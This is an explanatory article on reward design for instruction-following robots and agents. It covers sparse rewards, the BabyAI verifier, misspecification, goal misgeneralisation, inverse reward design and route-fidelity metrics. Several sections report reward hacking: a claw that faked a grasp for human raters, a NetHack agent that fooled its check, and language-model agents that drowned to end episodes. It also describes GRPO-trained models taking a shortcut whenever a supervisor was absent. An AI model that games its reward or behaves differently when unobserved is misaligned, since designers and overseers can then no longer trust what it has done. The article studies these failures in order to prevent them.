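# Reward design for agents that follow language commands in physical and simulated environments

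## What a reward is when the task is given in words

An instruction-following agent is a robot or simulated character that receives a sentence such as "put the red cup on the shelf" and tries to do what it describes. One way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, a *reward function* gives the result a numerical score, and training adjusts the agent so that it gets high scores more often. Reward design means writing that function. Training uses no other information about what the speaker wanted, so if the function gives a high score to something the speaker did not mean, the agent learns to do that instead.

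As an example, a red cup and a blue cup start on a table in a small kitchen, and somebody tells a robot arm to put the red one on a shelf. Current robots handle commands of this kind. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table on request, picks up a watering can and places it in a green bin on the bottom shelf.

### From SHRDLU to vision-language-action models

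The first well-known program that followed language commands had no reward. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1972) carried out typed commands about a simulated physical world and asked a question when it needed more information. Winograd had written the grammar and the physical meaning of every word by hand, so the program could not learn a new concept or action, as Hermann, Hill and colleagues recount in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) lists several later systems, from 2004 to 2015, that still relied on explicit structure. They parsed the instruction into a formal language and matched its parts to objects in the world.

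Learned agents have no hand-coded rules for what words such as "red" mean. Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent that learned from pixels and a string of words, receiving +1 for selecting the object that the words named and −1 for selecting another. Somebody still has to use the meaning of "red" to decide which object earns the +1, so the hand-coding has moved from the agent into the reward.

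Later robot policies were built on models that had already learned a good deal of language. A vision-language model (VLM) is a large pretrained network that takes images and text as input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a VLM that outputs motor actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the type to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, and output eight numbers that specified a position, angle and opening for the gripper. It repeated this with a new image each time, perhaps dozens of times for one command. RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in its robot data, because it had learned her name and face from web data. It learned the movements from more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people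 recorded over 17 months by steering 13 robots remotely.

The current models in late 2026 descend from that design. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November and calls it its most capable VLA (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). According to company figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates across more than 200 real tasks were 30% to 100% above the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and a humanoid sorting metal brackets in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants had a 96% success rate. DeepMind did not publish the number of trials behind the 96%. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a rival model that follows commands absent from its training data. A dedicated robot model may not be necessary. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee connected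 the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations.

### One function for every sentence

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the present state and action, a reward function, and a number of steps. Language adds one more ingredient, the instruction, written *c*. At step *t* the world is in state $s_t$. The agent sees an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and holds the instruction. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, gives a probability $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, c)$ to each possible action. The agent acts and receives the reward $r(s_t, c)$. Training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

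$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, c)\right]$$

The expectation averages over everything that varies between episodes, including the instruction. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.37 if it arrives at step 100 and as 0.13 at step 200, so a policy that shelves the cup quickly scores higher than one that takes longer.

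Recent work on VLAs mostly uses simple rewards. In *PF-RL* (2026), the reward maps a state and an instruction to 1 if the task is complete and to 0 otherwise. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) also lets the reward depend on the action. A reward that arrives only when the task is finished is called a *sparse reward*. A reward that depends only on a single state and the instruction cannot specify *how* the robot should move, so a command like "Carry the cup slowly" needs a reward that also depends on the action or the whole path.

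A reward for many commands has to cover far more cases than a reward for one. If a red cup and a blue cup can each be on the table or on the shelf, the kitchen has four possible arrangements, and a designer who only ever wants the red cup on the shelf has four cases to get right. With four commands, one for each cup and place, there are sixteen pairs of arrangement and command, and eight of them should earn a 1. The arrangement with the red cup on the shelf and the blue cup on the table is a success under "put the red cup on the shelf" and a failure under "put the blue cup on the shelf". With ten objects and five places, there are 50 commands and about 9.8 million arrangements, or nearly 490 million pairs. That is too many to label by hand, so the designer writes a general rule, which has to identify the object the words refer to and what "on" requires of that object. The rule has to be right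 for every pair, because the agent will find the pairs where it wrongly gives a high reward during training.

The notation r(*s*, *c*) hides the step from the command to the task. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) defines its reward on the task rather than the sentence, so any episode that opens the drawer earns 1, whether the robot heard "open the drawer" or "pull the handle toward you". This is easy when the designer picks the task first and then attaches a sentence to it, as in most simulators. In a real kitchen, the reward function receives a person's words but not the *intended task*, meaning what that person wants done.

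The source of the reward also depends on whether the state can be read directly. Code inside a simulator can look up the exact coordinates of the red cup. On a physical robot those coordinates aren't directly available, so the reward has to come from a camera, a sensor or a human observer.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

Most robots learn to follow commands without reinforcement learning. Robot models still learn mainly from demonstrations, according to *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its own training method. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through the task, and training makes the policy more likely to output the person's actions when it gets the same image and sentence. No one has to write the reward r(*s*, *c*), because the demonstrator understood the command and moved accordingly, so its meaning is already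 in the data. This is a big advantage, and imitation learning would probably be enough for a kitchen with two cups.

Physical Intelligence reports that training on demonstrations alone readily gets a robot to succeed half of the time, but very rarely every time. A policy that imitates makes small errors, which compound. If it misses a cup's handle by a centimetre and the cup turns, the camera shows a scene unlike any demonstration, so the next error is likely to be larger. Copying the robot's own attempts would not help, since the policy would learn to repeat its mistakes. A reward is needed to mark which attempts were good.

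In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) ran a VLA on real tasks, labelled each episode with its outcome, and let experts take over during some mistakes. They then trained a second network to estimate, from the image and the command, how far the robot was from success, and used changes in that estimate to give the policy feedback on which of its actions had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, the number of successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Part of the gain may be due to the human corrections, which were also in the training data. The researchers specialised the model to one application at a time (coffee, laundry, boxes), so the experiment is good evidence that reward improves execution but weak evidence about whether reward can teach a robot to distinguish between commands.

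A learned reward can also transfer to new environments better than a learned policy. *From Language to Goals* (2019) found that agents did better in unfamiliar test environments when they trained there with a learned reward function than when they reused a policy they had already learned.

The drawback of training with a reward is that the policy can exploit it. A policy trained by imitation has no reward to maximize, so although it can still learn the wrong thing from its demonstrations, it will not search for behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

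### Reward and loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights to lower a quantity called a *loss*. Reinforcement learning algorithms have losses too, so "reward" and "loss" are easy to confuse. For design, the important distinction is between a signal that depends on the effects of the agent's actions and one that measures how well the network's outputs match a known answer.

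Hermann and colleagues trained one network with both a reward and *auxiliary objectives*, which are additional training losses that share the network with the policy. The agent earned the reward by selecting an object. The auxiliary objectives were to predict the next camera image and to predict the words of the instruction from what was in view. Good predictions earned no reward, but learning to make them changed what the shared layers represented (edges, colours, the effect of turning left), which gave the policy better features to use.

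The prediction loss would have a quite different effect if it were used as a reward. If the kitchen robot were rewarded for predicting the next image, its best plan would be to face a blank wall and keep still. As a loss, the same quantity gives the policy no direct credit for facing the wall, because the gradient improves the prediction for whatever the camera shows. The loss can still affect behaviour indirectly, through the shared weights.

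Designers have tried to encourage these agents to reach the goal, predict accurately and interpret commands consistently. Reaching the goal is hard to specify because "on the shelf" has to become a test on coordinates or pixels that no unintended arrangement passes. Accurate prediction is a difficult target because most of what a camera records has nothing to do with the command, so a network can greatly lower its error by modelling irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. Consistent interpretation means behaving the same way for "put the red cup on the shelf" and "the red cup goes on the shelf". It does not ensure correctness, because a policy that fetches the blue cup both times is also consistent.

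### Misspecification, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences. For an agent that follows instructions, *reward misspecification* is a difference between the reward used in training and the intended task. Suppose the designer of the kitchen reward gives 1 if the red cup is at least as high as the shelf board at the end of the episode, and 0 otherwise. A cup standing on the shelf earns 1, but so does a cup held in the robot's gripper half a metre in front of the shelf. The reward is misspecified as soon as the designer writes it, whether or not any policy ever encounters the error.

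*Reward hacking* is getting high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward function without completing the intended task. Here the policy lifts the red cup to shelf height and holds it there until time runs out. Training is likely to lead to this behavior. The robot must lift the cup before it can place it, so it learns to lift first. Placing the cup adds no reward, and letting go risks knocking it to the floor.

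Replacing coded rewards with human judges does not remove the problem. Ngo and colleagues retell a case in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it *looked* like a grasp. The problem is not confined to small or old systems either. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and argue that large pretrained models can make these failures worse. They give the example of a household cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and might hide things under tables. Anecdotes show that such failures occur in many places, but not how often they occur.

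*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. Imagine that the kitchen check has been repaired, so that it gives a reward only when the red cup rests on the shelf and the gripper has let go. If every training command was about the red cup and the red cup always stood on the left, "put the left-hand cup on the shelf" earns the same reward as "put the red cup on the shelf", and the policy may learn either. If the cups are then swapped, a policy that learned the first will competently shelve the blue one. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy is incompetent in the new situation and, for example, drops the cup. Their example of goal misgeneralisation is a toy world that rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. In a test with plenty of keys, the policy kept collecting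 them long after they had stopped being useful.

Hacking and misgeneralisation can produce the same visible failure, such as the wrong cup on the shelf. Running the reward function on the failed episode can tell them apart. If it returns 1, the reward is wrong and needs to be rewritten. If it returns 0, the reward was correct, and more varied training scenes are more likely to help.

This test gives a less clear answer when a reward was adequate for every scene its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava because there is none where she trains the robot. The robot behaves correctly throughout training, but drives into lava when it later encounters some. Similarly, in the kitchen, a check that rewards any red object on the shelf does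 no harm until somebody buys a red bowl. Such a reward is correct on the training scenes, and nothing in a log of training episodes would look wrong.

One proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as its definition. The robot considers all the reward functions that would have led to equally good behaviour in the training scenes, and plans cautiously where they disagree. If the cup was the only red object in the training kitchen, "any red object" and "the red cup" both fit what the robot saw. A robot that considers both would pick up the cup even when other red objects are present, because the cup satisfies either. The method needs a space of candidate rewards that includes the intended task.

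## Writing a check for whether the command was carried out

A sparse reward needs a short program that checks whether the agent has done what the command asked. Writing one takes several decisions, and an error in any of them can teach the agent the wrong behavior.

### From a sentence to a test

The designer first lists the arrangements that satisfy the command. For "put the red cup on the shelf", an upright cup on the bare board counts. A cup lying on its side probably counts too, though the owner may not want it that way. A cup standing on a book that lies on the shelf is "on the shelf" in ordinary English, but a test for contact between cup and board returns 0. This is a *false negative*, a reward withheld from behaviour that fulfils the command. A *false positive* is a reward for behaviour that fails it, such as holding the cup in the air at shelf height. False negatives mostly slow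 learning, as long as the agent can still succeed in other ways. False positives are usually worse, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

The designer then has to turn the list into measurements. A reasonable test might require that the cup's base be within 1 cm of the board or of something resting on the board, the cup be within 20 degrees of upright, the gripper be at least 5 cm away, and the cup not be moving. The designer has to choose these numbers because the command doesn't include them.

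The timing of the test also matters. If the program runs it only at the end of the episode, an agent that puts the cup on the shelf early but later knocks it off gets no credit. If the episode ends at the first success, a cup that is sliding along the shelf and about to fall off might pass, so the test needs the condition about movement. A third option is to give the reward at every step on which the test passes. This favours finishing early, but it also lets small rewards for partial success add up over a long episode.

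Checking a command such as "open the door, then pick up the key" requires a record of earlier events, since the final state does not show which action came first. Commands about the route itself need a reward that scores the whole path. The next section covers such rewards.

### BabyAI's automatic verifier

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest example of a complete check. The agent moves around a grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It sees a 7-by-7 patch of cells in front of it and reads an instruction such as "put a ball next to the blue door". A program called the verifier checks whether the agent's sequence of actions achieved the goal.

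The verifier can do this because a small grammar generates every instruction. The four kinds of task are going to an object, picking one up, opening a door, and putting one object next to another. Instructions describe an object by its type and optionally by its colour and location, such as "on your left". "And" requires both tasks in either order, while "then" and "after you" fix the order. The grammar uses only about 30 words but produces 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. A few tests for the verbs and a few rules for combining them are enough to check them all.

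Small words in an instruction change what counts as success. An agent told to "go to a red door" succeeds at any red door. "On your left" has to refer to the agent's starting position, since otherwise the agent could change which object the phrase describes by turning round. The instructions also leave out necessary steps. An agent told to open a door may first have to find a key or move a box out of the way, and the verifier neither requires nor rewards those steps.

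In their reinforcement learning experiments, an agent that completed the whole instruction received

$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{n_{\max}}$$

where *n* is the number of steps it took and $n_{\max}$ is the limit for that episode. Anything less than full completion earned 0. With a limit of 100 steps, success after 10 steps is worth 0.91, success after 50 is worth 0.55, and success on the last permitted step is still worth 0.1. Speed therefore matters, but a slow success always beats a failure.

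Automating the check is important because reinforcement learning requires judging so many episodes. The BabyAI agent needed between 0.9 and 1.1 million episodes to reach 99% success at going to a named object in a single room. A person judging one episode every ten seconds, day and night, would need nearly four months to judge a million.

The approach does not extend to ordinary English. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose an artificial language so that they could fully control what each instruction meant. "Next to" can mean an adjacent cell in a grid, but in a kitchen it might mean 5 cm for two cups and a metre for two chairs. "Tidy the counter" has no agreed test. A complete check for English would need a complete interpreter of English, which is the argument behind AGILE, which learns the reward from examples instead.

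### Payoffs for wrong objects and for time

Suppose a robot is asked to put the red cup on the shelf and shelves the blue one instead. If this mistake earns a reward of 0, the same as doing nothing, guessing can be the best policy. When each episode ends as soon as a cup is shelved and the next starts immediately, an agent that grabs the nearest cup can complete more episodes in the same time than one that looks at both cups first.

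| | Careful agent | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 100 | 40 |
| Correct cup | 95% | 50% |
| Episodes per 1,000 steps | 10 | 25 |
| Reward per 1,000 steps, wrong cup = 0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Reward per 1,000 steps, wrong cup = −1 | 9.0 | 0 |

If the reward for the wrong cup is 0, the guesser earns about a third more than the careful agent, even though it ignores the colour word. A reward of −1 reduces the guesser's total to zero and lowers the careful agent's by only 0.5. At −0.25, both earn the same, about 9.4.

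The result also depends on how training counts reward. If each episode is scored separately with a discount factor of 0.99, the careful agent is slightly ahead even without a penalty, at 0.35 against 0.33. With a discount factor of 0.98, the guesser is ahead, at 0.22 against 0.13. Designers often choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to language, so relying on it to make the agent read the instruction seems unwise. With a penalty of −1, the guesser earns nothing at any discount factor.

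A large penalty for wrong picks can discourage an untrained agent from picking anything, because its picks are more or less random. With four cups, +1 for the right one and −1 for a wrong one, a random pick earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so the agent can improve its score by touching nothing and may never pick up enough cups to learn which is which. A random pick among *k* objects has a positive average reward only if the penalty is below 1/(*k* − 1), which is 1 for two cups and a third for four. One solution is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

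An episode can continue after a wrong choice. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the BabyAI level *Action Obj Door* lists only two ways for an episode to end, finishing the instruction and running out of time. Under that rule, an agent can try one object after another until something works, losing only time on its mistakes.

Penalizing time directly, with a small negative reward on every step, can teach an agent to end the episode early instead of carrying out the command. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models to act in small text-based grid worlds. In one of these, an island, the agent lost 1 point per step, and the episode ended when it reached the goal or entered the water. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. An agent loses 50 points by wandering for 50 steps but only 5 by drowning on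 the fifth step, so drowning is the better policy for an agent that rarely finds the goal. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one training run, but the improvement did not hold across runs. BabyAI's formula avoids this problem because the reward is never negative, so an agent gains nothing by ending an episode early without success.

### How checks fail

Vague words are the most common source of trouble. If the designer defines "next to the blue cup" as within 10 cm, a policy under time pressure will tend to stop at 9.9 cm, because moving the object closer earns no more reward. Whether this matters depends on how far the threshold is from what people would accept. A stricter threshold than the speaker needs leaves some margin but produces more false negatives.

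A more serious failure comes from measuring something that usually accompanies the goal instead of the goal itself. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Stacking the bricks earned a reward of 1. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the researchers added smaller rewards, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table. They reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But in an early design, the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the 0.25 reward by flipping the brick over.

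DeepMind (2020) later made this a standard example of reward hacking, describing a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong version of the article, *Specification gaming*, explains that the reward was a fixed amount for passing 3 cm, although DeepMind's description suggests that it grew with height. The amount was reasonable but the measuring point was wrong, so measuring from the brick's centre would have removed most of the benefit of flipping.

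The same project had two other failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards. They started episodes at points along a successful attempt, some with the brick already in the gripper. The agent then learned the whole task within a million steps, with only a reward of 1 for stacked bricks.

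A check can also read the wrong variable, even in a world with exact rules. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game, whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The check looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mold, and began to hallucinate. Hallucinating in NetHack makes every monster appear as a random other one, so eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle and the check passed. The recorded success rate of 40% looked like a breakthrough until the researchers watched the agent play. Earlier, weaker agents had never found the trick, so a check that worked for one generation of agents may still fail with the next.

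An agent can achieve the goal and still do damage along the way. If the robot sweeps the blue cup onto the floor while reaching for the shelf, the red cup still ends up where it should and the check returns 1. Researchers call such damage a *negative side effect*. The speaker did not mention the blue cup because no person would need to be told to avoid knocking it over. A designer can subtract reward for each broken object, but has to anticipate which objects might break. A general penalty for moving anything the command did not name covers more cases, but it would also penalize a BabyAI agent for clearing a box out of a doorway, which the task sometimes requires.

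In other cases the fault lies in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their cases, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room with sensible rewards for hiding and finding. The hiders discovered that they could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which kept the seekers from using it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the room, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The right solution is usually to fix the physics. A simulated robot arm that wedges a cup halfway into a shelf board might pass every test for the cup being on the shelf, but the behaviour would be useless on a real arm.

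### Pushing instead of grasping

An unexpected way of passing the check can be acceptable. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained a vision-language-action model in simulation with a sparse reward of 1 for success. In every demonstration of a task to move a can to a pot, the arm grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can across the table instead. It also pushed the object when the task was to place one object beside another. The researchers call this "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut, and describe it as a more efficient solution that the model discovered. They attribute it to the reward, which was the same for pushing as for grasping.

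An arm that pushes the can to the pot has carried out the command "move the can to the pot". The command specifies where the can should end up but not how it should get there, so the push is not reward hacking. If the command had been "pick up the can and put it by the pot", the same push would have been a failure, and a check of the can's final position would have missed it. The wording doesn't always include everything the speaker wants. Somebody who asks a robot to move an open can of paint presumably wants it lifted, or at least not tipped over. The useful test is whether the speaker would accept the result after watching the whole episode, including whatever else the robot disturbed.

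It also matters whether the new method works outside the simulator. Pushing depends on friction, which simulators only approximate, and on a clear path across the table. Li and colleagues tested policies on physical arms, where the average success rate over four tasks rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, but neither of the pushing tasks was among the four. Their results therefore support pushing as a solution in simulation but leave open whether it works on a real table.

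The experiment is also good evidence that simple checks can work. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with language instructions, a model that had seen one demonstration per task succeeded 48.9% of the time, and reinforcement learning with the 0-or-1 reward raised this to 96.9%. However, training failed completely when the starting model never succeeded, and brought negligible gains when it succeeded less than 5% of the time.

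### Whether more training removes an exploit

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether a policy stuck on an exploit eventually stops using it. They used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Several of these have both an *observed reward*, which the agent receives, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns the observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. An agent can collect the observed reward by stepping on and off a single arrow.

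GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the task. Part of the problem might have been that the prompts did not state the goal, so the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. The instruction raised its hidden score from −9 to 22 but was not enough to match a reasoning version of the same model, which scored 48 without being told the goal.

They then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. GRPO samples several attempts from the same starting point and makes the better ones more likely. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In another world, where a shortcut carried a penalty only while a supervisor was present, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, though the researchers stopped that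 run before it had fully converged. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards, with no comparable gap between them, so the gap came from training.

None of the usual fixes prevented the exploits. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes led to the same behaviour, as did showing the model its last ten steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploits. A small bonus for more random outputs had no effect on them, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent.

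Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models are competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and therefore never try the intended behaviour. That is plausible, but their Boat Race scores suggest a simpler explanation. The reasoning model that drove proper laps received an observed reward of 24, and the trained models that stepped back and forth received about 22, so even a model that explored widely would have little reason to prefer laps. In the supervisor world, the shortcut is the best policy under the observed reward whenever the supervisor is away. We can't expect more training to remove an exploit that earns as much reward as the intended behaviour. The designer has to change the reward, for instance by rewarding only completed laps. These are tiny worlds and the largest trained model was small by 2026 standards, but the argument about the reward does not depend on scale.

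### Treating the written reward as evidence

Somebody has to notice the error before they can change the reward, which is hard when the error involves something that was missing from training, like the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design* for such cases.

In their version, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. The designer writes down weights $\tilde{w}$. The robot works out how it would behave in the training world with those weights, and records the average feature counts $\tilde{\phi}$ of that behaviour. It then gives every candidate set of true weights *w* a probability:

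$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour that the written reward produces in training would also score well under *w*. The number β represents how competent the robot assumes the designer to be, *P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the robot sees the written reward, and *Z*(*w*) corrects for candidates that give every behaviour a high score. If the training world contained no lava, the lava count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is 0, so the weight on lava does not affect the formula's value and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

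The robot still has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the weight on a lava cell is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A five-step route through one lava cell scores −5 on average and −15 in the worst case, while a nine-step detour around the lava always scores −9. A robot that averages over the candidate weights therefore drives through the lava, while one that plans for the worst candidate takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of worst-case planning.

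"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland, measuring how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it. In a second test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per cell, as long as the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled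 lava as target.

The method has only been shown to work in simple settings. It assumes linear rewards and a simple model of designers' mistakes, and its inference requires solving a full planning problem, which would be slow in a realistic kitchen. The experiments also had one fixed task and no language. Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would steer around an unexpected pot of gold. This is a bigger drawback for a robot that takes commands, since people will constantly name objects that were not in the training kitchen, and a robot that avoided them all would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer questions. A robot unsure whether a red bowl counts as "the red cup" could ask the person who gave the command.

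## Rewarding the route as well as the destination

Checking only the final state doesn't show whether an agent followed the route it was given. An agent told to "go past the sofa, then through the left door, and stop at the piano" would pass even if it reached the piano through the door on the right. In vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a simulated building, early rewards and scores depended only on the end point, so such an agent counted as successful.

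### Room-to-Room and Room-for-Room

Room-to-Room (R2R), the field's standard task, dates from 2018. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints in photographed buildings and succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal. Each instruction was written by a person describing the shortest path from a start to a goal. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Stay on the Path* that this choice of paths hides whether the agent used the words about the route, since an agent that heads efficiently for the goal will follow the described route either way. In their tests in unfamiliar buildings, an agent succeeded 41% of the time with the full instruction, 22% with only its last five words and 13% with none.

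The Room-for-Room (R4R) dataset separates the route from the destination by joining two R2R paths, and their instructions, where one path ends close to the start of the other. The joined routes in the unfamiliar buildings average 20.2 m, while the shortest way from start to goal averages 10.1 m, so an agent that goes straight to the goal no longer follows the description by accident. The joined instructions can be odd, though. One has the agent go out of an exit door and wait, then turn around and enter a bedroom.

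### Scoring a path

*Success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a threshold distance $d_{th}$ of the goal, usually 3 m. *Success weighted by path length* (SPL) also penalises long paths. If *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L(Q)$ is the length of the agent's path *Q*, and $\ell$ is the shortest distance from start to goal, then

$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(L(Q),\, \ell)}$$

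Neither score uses the described route. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS), which compares the agent's path with a reference path *R*:

$$\text{CLS} = C \cdot \frac{C\,L(R)}{C\,L(R) + |C\,L(R) - L(Q)|}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} e^{-d(x,Q)/d_{th}}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of points on the reference path and $d(x,Q)$ is the distance from reference point $x$ to the nearest point the agent visited. The coverage *C* is 1 if the agent visited every reference point and falls as the agent's path gets farther from those points. The fraction lowers the score if the path is longer or shorter than expected for its coverage.

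CLS ignores order. Suppose three places lie 3 m apart and the instruction is to visit them in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *a*. An agent that goes *a*, *c*, *b*, *a* gets a perfect CLS of 1, although it might have been told to fetch a newspaper at *b* and leave it at *c*. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a measure that avoids this. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs the points of two paths in order, first with first and last with last. Every point needs at least one partner, and the pairing can't run backwards. DTW is the smallest total distance that any such pairing achieves, and the normalised version is

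$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\, d_{th}}\right)$$

The agent that visited the places in the wrong order gets an nDTW of 0.61.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose the robot faces a wall with two doors. The piano is 3 m away, through the right door. The sofa and the left door are 4 m to the robot's left, and the speaker wants the robot to go that way because the floor by the right door is wet. The reference path, in metres, is (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 4), (3, 0), which is 11 m long. A robot that ignores the instruction goes straight from (0, 0) to (3, 0).

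The DTW comes from a table with a row for each reference point and a column for each point the robot visited. Each cell holds the distance between its two points plus the smallest value in the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above left. Straight-line distances are good enough here, though simulators normally use walking distances.

| Reference point | Robot at start (0, 0) | Robot at piano (3, 0) |
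|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Past the sofa (0, 4) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Through the left door (3, 4) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Piano (3, 0) | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

The last cell gives a DTW of 8, so nDTW is exp(−8/12) = 0.51. A robot that follows the instructed route but cuts the corners by a metre, through (0, 3) and (3, 3), ends at the same place. Two of its points are 1 m off, so the DTW is 2 and nDTW is exp(−2/12) = 0.85.

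| | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the right door | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Past the sofa, through the left door | 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

SPL ranks the two robots the wrong way round. Success rate doesn't separate them at all.

Ilharco and colleagues also compared the measures with human judgement. Nine people ranked sets of five random paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow a given path. nDTW agreed with their rankings better than CLS did in 162 sets and worse in 46. However, the raters saw lines on a grid without any instruction, so the study supports nDTW as a measure of similarity between paths but gives little evidence of how well it measures whether a path satisfies a sentence.

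### Goal rewards and fidelity rewards

Both groups trained agents on R4R with a goal-oriented and a fidelity-oriented reward. Jain and colleagues' goal reward gave the agent the reduction in its distance to the goal at each step, plus 1 at the end of the episode if it succeeded. Without discounting, the step rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because the distances in between cancel. The obedient robot in the example loses 1.24 on its way to the sofa and later gets it back, so both robots finish with 3 + 1 = 4. With discounting, the robot that took the wrong door earns more because its reward arrives sooner.

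Their fidelity reward was 0 until the end of the episode and then

$$r = S + \text{CLS}(R, Q)$$

This gives the obedient robot 1.82 and the disobedient one 1.40. A robot that takes the correct route but stops just inside the left door, 4 m short of the piano, earns only 0.67, less than half the disobedient robot's reward. If avoiding the wet floor mattered more than reaching the piano, the designer would have to weight CLS nearly four times as heavily to rank this robot above the disobedient one.

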